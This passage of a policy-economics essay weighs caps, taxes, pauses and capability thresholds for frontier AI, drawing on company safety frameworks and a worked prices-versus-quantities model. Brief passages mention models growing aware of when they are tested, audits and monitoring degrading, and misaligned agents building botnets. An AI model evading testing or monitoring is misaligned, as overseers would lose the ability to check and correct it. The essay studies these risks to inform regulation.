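The results also depend on the risk and on who is choosing. If the risk is 2 percent a year, society should stop at once for either value of γ, because the ratio of growth to risk is 5, below the current multiple of 6. Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ = 2 and the original risk, someone who consumes half the American average would want to continue for eleven and a half years instead of four and a half. Regulators in a rich country and a poor country could therefore want different limits even if they agreed about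 the danger.

### Longer lives

A second model in the same paper allows AI to improve health. It replaces the yearly risk with a single risk of extinction, taken when society adopts the technology. With γ = 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption, delivered immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because utility can never exceed 7 and is already 6. But if AI raises growth to 10 percent and also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. It is so much higher because extra years of life keep their value for people who have all the goods they want.

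Health gains diminish too, although more slowly. In the version with infinite consumption, total welfare is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate, both initially 1 percent. The first halving of the death rate raises welfare by 33 percent, the second by 20 percent and the third by 11 percent. These gains are still large, and they are probably the best reason to think that the value of capability could stay high for a long time. The value of AI that speeds up scientific research in general could also stay high, since each discovery can make others easier.

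Jones treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. He accepts that many people would consider the second much worse, and doing so would lower all the acceptable risks. His model also assumes that the AI that raises growth delivers the health gains. If clinical trials were the bottleneck, a more capable model might only increase the number of drugs waiting to be tested.

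### Evidence from programmers and customers

Software development gives the best evidence so far on how much of AI's output turns into value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to keep private AI use out of the comparison group. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

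The results for successive tools are more useful for estimating marginal value. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised releases by 10 percent, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20 percent. If these effects compound, they account for the whole 30 percent rise in releases, so agents that work on their own seem to have added almost nothing to releases, though they added to commits. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

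They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. With that elasticity in the earlier formula, if writing code made up half the value of a release, unlimited free code would raise releases by only 26 percent. This is good evidence that the value of more code falls quickly while people still have to check it, but much weaker evidence about a model that could do the checking, which would remove the bottleneck. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads.

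Evidence on which models firms use is thinner. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models", which suggests that further capability is worth little to them. But she sells AI services and gave no data. PYMNTS also cites Ramp's AI Index, in which the top 1 percent of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' enterprise revenue. Marginal value depends on the customers who would pay most for the next improvement, so it could remain high even if the other 99 percent never noticed a new release.

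Price gaps between the best models and the next best are an imperfect measure of marginal value. A customer who pays $10 more for the better model might value the difference at $100. Competition can also shrink the gap without making capability any less useful, and PYMNTS describes open-weight and Chinese models as undercutting the leading companies on price. The price per finished task is a better guide than the price per token, since a model with a higher token price can cost less to use if it needs fewer attempts. But even the price per task measures only what customers pay, which leaves out a lead's value to its owner and any benefit to the public.

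### Delay and permanent loss

A permanent cap forgoes all the value of further capability, while a delay of a few weeks, like the training pauses that AI companies announced in 2026, forgoes only the value of having it earlier. Suppose the next unit of capability would produce benefits of 1 a year indefinitely, worth 20 today at a discount rate of 5 percent. A permanent ban would forgo all 20, while a four-week delay would forgo about 0.08.

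The two measures therefore need very different justifications. If a catastrophe would do damage of 1,000, the permanent ban is worthwhile if the unit adds more than 2 percentage points to the risk, while the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.008 percentage points. But a four-week delay lowers the risk only if people use the time to improve safeguards or learn about the danger; otherwise it just postpones the same catastrophe.

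Faster growth would raise the cost of delay, but a short delay would still cost fairly little. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a four-week delay would leave output about 0.6 percent lower at each later date for as long as the faster growth lasted. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. By that standard, the four-week delay would be justified if it reduced risk about as effectively as the spending. A one-year delay would leave output nearly 8 percent lower, so it would have to reduce risk by far more.

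Some of the value lost during a short delay can't be recovered. If a new capability led to treatments that saved a million lives a year, getting them four weeks late would mean about 77,000 more deaths. A company's entire lead over a rival might be four weeks, so it could lose most of a model's private value even if society lost very little.

Jones suggests in *The A.I. Dilemma* that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer lower the risk. A similarly titled forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends his model to calculate the best length of pause. A later correction fixed a coding error that had made the model settle on answers that were only locally best, and the corrected version recommends pausing in some cases.

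Repeated delays can add up to a lasting slowdown in progress. If developers normally take six months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation is then delayed another six, progress is half as fast. After ten years, the frontier would be where it could have been after five, and the gap would still be growing.

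## What safety frameworks and policy proposals assume

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy that names levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One such level might be the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A company would have good reason to set these thresholds even if harm rose smoothly with capability, so their existence does not show that harm jumps there.

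### Working back from a tolerable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how a company could set a capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. For example, it might decide that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It then builds a risk model of how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, and uses it to identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That capability becomes the threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards.

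Some industries compare estimated risks directly with a numerical limit. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues don't yet recommend relying on such comparisons for AI, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They want the tolerable risk to inform the capability threshold without fully determining it. They also think regulators can set the tolerable risk more legitimately than companies can, since the choice involves weighing harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

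A capability threshold based on how much risk society tolerates can exist even if marginal damage is constant. Suppose each unit of capability adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that does damage of 1,000. If society tolerates a 2 percent chance, the threshold is 20 units. Each additional unit raises expected yearly damage by 1, both below and above that threshold.

A threshold is still useful because safeguards often can't be bought in small amounts. Suppose a monitoring system costs 18 a year at any level of capability and prevents 90 percent of the damage. At a capability of 10, where the damage is 10 a year, it prevents 9 and isn't worth buying. At a capability of 20, where the damage is 20, it prevents 18 and breaks even. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to rationalize accepting more risk later, which Koessler and colleagues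 list as an advantage of risk limits.

Once the safeguards are in place, expected damage drops from 20 to 2, then rises by 0.1 per unit of capability, returning to 20 only when capability reaches 200. A framework that works can therefore make expected damage drop suddenly at its own threshold. Pizer's method of inferring beliefs about damage from a recommended policy would mislead here, because a smooth damage curve and one with a cliff could both justify the same threshold.

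A threshold of this kind imposes a fixed cost on developers, rather than a tax or a cap. Crossing it costs 18 a year, however far they then go. If the next unit of capability is worth 5 a year to a developer and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before, continuing is worth only 15 a year in total, so the developer stops at the threshold. If the next unit is worth 8, continuing is worth 36, so the developer buys the safeguards and continues.

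### What the companies' definitions imply

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its High level requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model, and its Critical level also requires them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

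| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What this implies about damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | More of a known harm, possibly rising smoothly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | A new kind of harm, which could start abruptly |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Many more potential attackers |
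| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A much larger loss per attack |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Give enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | A large increase in expected damage, of any shape |

Only OpenAI's Critical level comes close to describing a jump in damage, and even there the new routes to harm could open one at a time. DeepMind's definition is the closest to expected damage as economists use the term, but it covers how much harm a model adds without specifying how much more the next model would add.

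Marginal damage at CB-1 could be steep or gradual. If one in a million people able to make a weapon tried to use it each year, 10,000 able people would produce one attempt a century, and 10 million would produce ten a year. If the additional people had all lacked the same skill, a model that supplied it would cause most of that rise at once. If they had lacked different skills, the number of attempts would grow gradually over several generations of models. With CB-2, the larger loss from an attack magnifies any acceleration in its probability, so marginal damage could be steep even if the number of capable attackers grew slowly.

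A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the second test responds too late, because seven months at five times the normal pace produce almost three years of progress. It notes that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up instead, which would allow only fourteen months of progress in the same period. Responding late does limited harm if damage rises slowly, but the test is useless if the acceleration cannot be stopped once it starts.

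The post proposes halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. This rule would remove the wait for several months of evidence, but it would need better tests. METR considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, some twenty times longer. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow from 16 hours to 330 in about a year and a half.

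### When a company cannot tell

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, but only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

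OpenAI strengthened its controls more than three weeks before it made the designation. This makes sense if the company was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose extra safeguards cost 18 and would prevent damage of 900, but only if the model has crossed the threshold. They are worth adding once the probability that it has crossed exceeds 2 percent. In that case, the sudden change in treatment marks the point where the company thought a crossing was likely enough to justify the safeguards, which could be well below the capability at which damage would start.

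Anthropic has faced the same difficulty with biology. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A different evaluator could reasonably have concluded that it had.

This difficulty was also one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The company explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory trials produced results. The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. A report that estimates risk at the current level of capability suits a gradual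 damage curve better than a single threshold does, though it also gives the company more room for judgement.

The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. If a rival would reach the same capability one month later with equally weak safeguards, a pause prevents about one month of damage, however steep the damage curve is. But if every company reasons this way, none pauses, even when all would prefer a general pause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later calls for common rules address this problem.

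### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

Safeguards that stop a constant share of damage flatten the curve, but safeguards that work less well on better models can make it steeper. Let D be the damage a system would do without safeguards and w the share that gets past them, so that

remaining damage = wD

marginal damage = w × (rise in D per unit) + D × (rise in w per unit).

Suppose the damage without safeguards, D, is 100 and rises by 5 per unit of capability, and the share that safeguards let through, w, is 10 percent. If w stays constant, marginal damage is 0.5. If w rises by one percentage point per unit, marginal damage is 1.5 and increases by 0.1 with each further unit. This increase is due entirely to the weakening safeguards, since D rises linearly.

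OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If he is right, a regulator could flatten the marginal damage curve by funding better monitoring, and would have a stronger case for a cap until monitoring improved.

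### Limits on computing power

In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any one AI system. A fixed cap makes most sense if damage rises steeply just above it, but the regulator also has to know how much computing power it takes to reach that point, and that amount falls as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after three years a developer at the cap could get results that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year.

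felipecalerof's proposal, a hard cap on research computing with a progressive tax beneath it, needs a damage curve with two parts. Marginal damage must rise gradually at first, or a constant tax rate would do, and then become very steep near the cap. If nobody knows where the steep part begins, the jump in expected damage spreads out and a rising tax could cover the whole range. The hard cap would then need another justification, such as the risk that developers respond to the tax less than the regulator expects.

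Tradable permits for computing power suit damage that depends on the total computing power used and rises steeply enough to need a fixed limit. If a government issues permits for 100 units, ten companies can use 10 units each, or one company can buy all 100. Both obey the limit, but the single company would probably build more capable AI than any of the ten. The government could prevent this by capping how many permits one company may hold, but most of the protection against frontier risks would then come from that cap rather than from the trading scheme.

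Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research over rules that block models above certain capability thresholds. He also accepts that governments should have the power to block models, even though the state of risk assessment makes contested judgements about which ones to block unavoidable. His preference makes sense if officials can count chips more reliably than they can judge safety. But a capability threshold would still work after methods became more efficient.

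### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the danger of AI depends heavily on safeguards, training methods and whether developers hold back systems that seem to be going wrong, so the probability of disaster isn't fixed. On this view, the damage curve can move, which supports making further progress conditional on safeguards but doesn't show how steep the curve is. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. He proposed no values for the thresholds.

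His September essay suggests that he expects a steep section. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability". He also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned AI agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would far exceed the damage from the incidents of 2026. Damage would rise steeply over time, but if capability also grows quickly over those months, marginal damage could rise less sharply than the forecast suggests.

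The OpenAI essay, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. On this view, damage depends on the gap between the system's capability and that of people. If better tools and education raised human capability by 5 units, the damage curve would shift 5 units to the right and keep its slope, so the limit could also rise by 5 units.

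The argument doesn't show that damage would jump at any particular gap. People already rely on doctors and engineers whose work they can't fully follow, and control could weaken gradually as the gap widened. But OpenAI also wants proof of sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. If monitoring failed suddenly at some level, a cap that rises only with such proof would protect against the jump. If it failed gradually, the cap would cause some unnecessary delays, but these would do little harm as long as developers prepared the safeguards in advance.

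NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists three missing details: where the first limit should lie, who would verify that companies obey it and what would happen if a company didn't. According to the article, the two essays differ mainly in who decides, with OpenAI relying on an agreement among companies and Amodei on the law.

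### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei's most specific proposal is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

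If the first generation of self-improving AI takes 180 days to build the next, and each later generation takes 30 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 600 days. A 75-day wait before each model may contribute to the next would allow fewer than five rounds of improvement a year, however fast the research becomes. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year.

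The waiting period therefore limits how fast capabilities advance, but not the level they eventually reach. It is suited to preventing harms that arise because defenders, institutions or safety researchers can't keep up, and a feedback loop that nobody could stop once it started. It would do little about a capability that is dangerous however slowly it is developed. The definition of "significantly" more capable also matters, because a developer could split one large advance into several small ones that each fall outside the rule.

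Lifland has modelled how much time these measures would gain, assuming the longer wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. His median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain, are:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

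Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This received more attention than the 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he says his model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the postponement, so developers can make up much of the lost progress once training begins. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

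The case for postponing the training run depends more on what Anthropic does with the time than on the delay itself. According to UA.News, the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 further transfers under way, and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. If these changes reduce the damage the next model can do at a given capability, they could be worth far more than a delay of two or three days.

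### Perplexity as a measure of danger

OpenAI's proposed yardstick, perplexity, has implications for the damage curve. On 22 November Pachocki published the log perplexity of several models, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

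Free Press Journal reports that these abilities were not obvious in advance. Pachocki expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. If one were catastrophic and certain to appear in that window, expected marginal damage would be zero until the score fell to 0.70 and then very high. The best policy would then probably be a cap just before the window. But he has only a handful of earlier levels to extrapolate from, all from one company, and he chose them after seeing what the models could do. He hasn't claimed that the next abilities will be harmful, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

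The scale could also make damage look steep. No model can predict text perfectly, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Mint's *Explained* reports Pachocki's warning that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38 percent of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 13 percent. If Pachocki is right, a fixed charge per hundredth of a point would restrain developers less as models neared the floor, because each hundredth would be worth more to them. Each hundredth would also be more dangerous. A cap avoids that problem, though the regulator would still be unsure how much capability the cap allowed.

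Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 117, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, they score 0.90 and 0.65 per token. A cap at 0.70 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Dividing by characters instead would remove this discrepancy, but companies would still have to agree on which text to test.

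Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements after the main training run, including step-by-step reasoning, which Pachocki concedes has greatly increased what models can do. A developer at the cap could keep advancing that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on perplexity would cover those efficiency gains when they improve prediction, but a fixed cap on computing power would not.

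### Who would check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original date and decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before it listed its shares. The post accepts that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but it is right that outsiders can't tell how much restraint the delay represents.

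The same problem affects any rule that depends on risk reports. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports independent audits of such reports but argues that a determined company could probably game any written requirements. Business Standard notes that the industry has no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Until one exists, a waiting period has the practical advantage that an evaluator inside the company could check dates and access records, although the exemption for safety work would still require judgement.

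Other critics distrust the regulator more than the companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, argues that officials with the power to shut AI down would become a single point of failure, and that the leading companies would write the rules to keep others out. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, which protects small companies but not one that is about to catch up. UA.News reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is open and the public is wary of the industry. A cap set to protect incumbents would do harm even if marginal damage were steep, because its level would be unrelated to the point where damage begins.

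### Driving through fog

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants the car to stop.

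Whether slowing down helps a driver approaching a cliff in fog depends on how far the driver can see. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 cuts it by 69 percent and slowing from 90 to 85 cuts it by 11 percent. Either could save a driver who would otherwise see the edge slightly too late. If the fog hides the edge until the car is over it, slowing down only delays the fall. For AI, visibility corresponds to how much warning tests and smaller incidents give before a catastrophe. Unlike the driver, AI developers can also use the extra time to make crossing a dangerous capability threshold less harmful.

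Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long that would take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If each year of safety research halved the damage that AI at a given capability would do, two years would remove 75 percent of it. If each halving took five years, two years would remove only 24 percent.

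Neither Lifland's conclusion nor Häggström's requires a steep damage curve, since flat marginal damage can also be high enough to justify stopping.

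## The two slopes in one worked model

A small model can show how a falling value line and an uncertain damage threshold combine. Its numbers are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Let

marginal value = 10 − q + e

where q is frontier capability and e is +2 or −2 with equal probability. Developers know e, but the regulator doesn't. Passing the damage threshold costs 80, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 7 − w and 7 + w, so a larger w means more uncertainty around the same average. With no policy, developers go to 12 when e is +2 and to 8 when e is −2.

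The regulator must set one cap, or one tax per unit of capability, before it learns e. We compare each choice with that of an ideal regulator who sees e but not the threshold. The loss from a cap or tax is the average amount by which it falls short of this ideal.

### A known threshold

If w is zero, the threshold is at exactly 7. Going beyond it would benefit developers by at most 12.5 and harm society by 80, so the ideal level is 7 whatever e turns out to be. A cap at 7 achieves this without loss.

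Under a tax t, developers stop where marginal value equals t, at 12 − t when e is +2 and at 8 − t when e is −2. The regulator needs a tax of at least 5 to keep them from passing 7 when e is +2. But a tax of 5 stops them at 3 when e is −2. Marginal value would have fallen from 5 to 1 over the four units between 3 and 7, so those units would have been worth 12 in total. Society loses them half the time, so the expected loss is 6.

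Both the cap and the tax are far better than no regulation. Unregulated developers create value of 52 on average but always pass the threshold, so the net result is −28. The cap raises the result to 45.5, a gain of 73.5, and the tax raises it to 39.5, a gain of 67.5. The tax achieves about 92 percent of the cap's gain because, as in Pizer's simulations, most of the gain comes from avoiding the catastrophe.

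This figure depends on the regulator knowing that e never exceeds 2. If e follows a bell curve with the same variance, no tax is completely safe. The best tax is then about 5.8, but developers still pass the threshold about 8 percent of the time, and the tax achieves only about 75 percent of the cap's gain.

### Why a little uncertainty helps the cap

When w is above zero, each unit of capability within the range of possible thresholds adds 80/(2w), or 40/w, to expected damage. Units outside the range add nothing.

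| w | Possible thresholds | Marginal damage in that range | Best cap | Loss under the cap | Best tax | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | jump of 80 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 | 13.3 | 4 | 0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 3 to 11 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 to 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 to 14 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2 | 5.7 | 0 |

With w = 2, each unit between 5 and 9 adds 20 to expected damage and is worth at most 7. The ideal level is therefore 5 for either value of e, and a cap at 5 loses nothing. A tax has to be 7 to stop developers at 5 when e is +2, and the same tax stops them at 1 when e is −2. They again forgo four units, but the value of these units falls from 7 to 3 and totals 20, so the expected loss is 10.

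The tax does worse than with a known threshold because uncertainty has lowered the level at which danger begins. Capability is worth more around that lower level, so excessive restraint forgoes more benefit. Marginal damage still jumps from 0 to 20 there, which is more than enough to make crossing it a mistake. The tax's loss peaks at about 11.4 when w is just under 2.8. With more uncertainty than that, the regulator does better to lower the tax and accept some risk when e is +2.

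With w = 5, marginal damage is 8, and the ideal level is 4 when e is +2 and 2 when e is −2. The best cap, 2, is two units too low when e is +2. The best tax, 6, leads developers to choose a level of 6 when e is +2, which is two units too high. Each error causes a loss of 2 and occurs half the time, so the expected loss is 1 under either instrument. With w = 7, marginal damage is the same at every level developers might choose, so a tax of 5.7 always produces the ideal level. The best cap is always two units too high or too low, and the loss is 2.

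Learning about the threshold can therefore change which instrument is better. If a regulator sets a tax when w = 7, and research then narrows the range to w = 2, the regulator should switch to a cap, because even the best new tax would lose 10.

### Where the slope formula fails

The linear formula compares the slopes near the best level of output. Weitzman assumed that uncertainty about marginal cost was "sufficiently small" for quadratic curves to be accurate over the range in which output varies. In this model b is 1 and s² is 4, so the formula puts the advantage of the tax at 2(1 − d). With w = 7, d is zero and the formula's answer of 2 is exactly right. With w = 2, a regulator who measured marginal damage just above 5 would also find it flat and conclude that the tax was better by 2, but the cap is better by 10. Measuring across the jump would give an infinite slope and an infinite advantage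 for the cap, which is also wrong.

The jump also changes the benefit of better information. With smooth curves, cutting the regulator's error about value to a tenth reduces the loss a hundredfold. With w = 2, cutting the error from 2 to 0.2 reduces the tax's loss only tenfold, from 10 to 1.

Economists questioned the approximation early on. Malcomson (1978), in *Prices vs. Quantities: A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, criticised it, and Weitzman (1978) replied in the same issue of the journal. According to Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, the reply treats the slope of marginal cost as uncertain by dividing it by a random number. To apply this to AI, let marginal value fall at a rate of b/u, where u averages 1 and has variance v. A tax then produces the intended level of capability multiplied by u, so the error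 grows with the level. In a single period, the tax is better if

b × (average of 1/u − 1) > dv.

For small errors, the average of 1/u is about 1 + v, and the condition reduces to the usual comparison of b with d. This approximation fails for large errors. If u is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, v is 0.25 and the average of 1/u is 1.33, so the tax is better unless d is more than a third larger than b. With b = 2 and d = 2.5, the usual rule favors the cap, although the tax is very slightly better.

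Hoel and Karp argue that economists had mostly assumed errors that shift the whole cost line for mathematical convenience rather than realism. Their model, calibrated to greenhouse gases, favours taxes whether the error shifts the line or changes its slope. But when the slope is uncertain, a larger existing stock of pollution strengthens the case for quotas, while with a simple shift the stock has no effect on the comparison. Greater uncertainty about the slope also makes both the best tax and the best quota stricter.

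Curvature alone may not weaken the rule much. Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015), in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, tested nonlinear cost and benefit functions and found Weitzman largely correct. A jump in marginal damage is a more serious problem, because the curve then has no single slope at the point where the regulator needs one.

The formula also fails when marginal damage falls beyond the likely threshold. Suppose the catastrophe costs 20 instead of 80 and w is 2, so marginal damage is 5 between 5 and 9 and zero above 9. The ideal level is 5 when e is −2 and 12 when e is +2, because at +2 the extra value outweighs even the certain loss of 20. The formula assumes that the ideal level moves smoothly with e, but here it jumps. The best tax, 2.5, loses 2.1, and the best cap, 5, loses 2.25, so the tax's advantage is far smaller than the 2 that the formula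 gives for flat marginal damage.

Finally, the marginal value and marginal damage lines may never cross. In the original case with w = 2, the best cap is 5, where one more unit of capability is worth 5 on average. Marginal damage is zero just below that level and 20 just above it, so it never equals marginal value. A regulator following the usual advice to set the tax equal to marginal damage might charge 20 per unit. No unit is worth more than 12, so developers would build nothing and society would forgo value of 37.5.

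Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that this kind of argument for quantities works only if the state must charge a single rate even though harm is nonlinear. They think it more plausible that the state could vary the charge with the harm, or adjust the rate after learning that it was wrong. In the model, a regulator could charge nothing up to 5 and 20 per unit above that, and developers would stop at 5 whatever the value of e. With w = 5, a charge of 8 per unit above 2 would produce the ideal levels of 4 and 2 and so beat both the best cap and the best single tax.

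This is a strong objection to treating a cap as the only answer to a threshold, but the schedule, unlike a cap, can't work with a pass-or-fail test.

### A tax on compute is a different tax

So far the tax has been a charge per unit of capability, but a regulator would probably tax something easier to measure, such as computing power. Suppose capability is the base-2 logarithm of computing power, so that each doubling of computing power adds one unit of capability. A capability of 7 then takes 128 units of computing power, and a capability of 8 takes 256.

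A cap is the same on either scale, because a limit of 128 units of computing power is also a limit of 7 on capability. But a constant tax per unit of computing power becomes a rising tax on capability, with each further unit taxed twice as much as the one before. This increase makes the tax behave partly like a cap.

With a known threshold at 7, the compute tax has to make capability cost 5 per unit at that level. It then costs only 2.5 per unit at 6 and 1.25 at 5. When e is −2, developers go to about 5.8, whereas a constant tax on capability would have stopped them at 3. The expected losses from the best version of each instrument are:

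| w | Cap | Constant tax per unit of capability | Constant tax per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |

With w = 5, a cap and a tax on capability are equally good, and a tax on compute is better than either. With w = 7, the tax on compute is worse than the tax on capability, because the compute tax rises with capability while marginal damage stays constant.

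The effect can be large even with smooth curves. Let p be the tax per unit of capability at the best level. Under a compute tax, that charge rises by about 0.69p per unit of capability near this level, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For small errors, the compute tax is better than a cap if

d < b + 1.39p.

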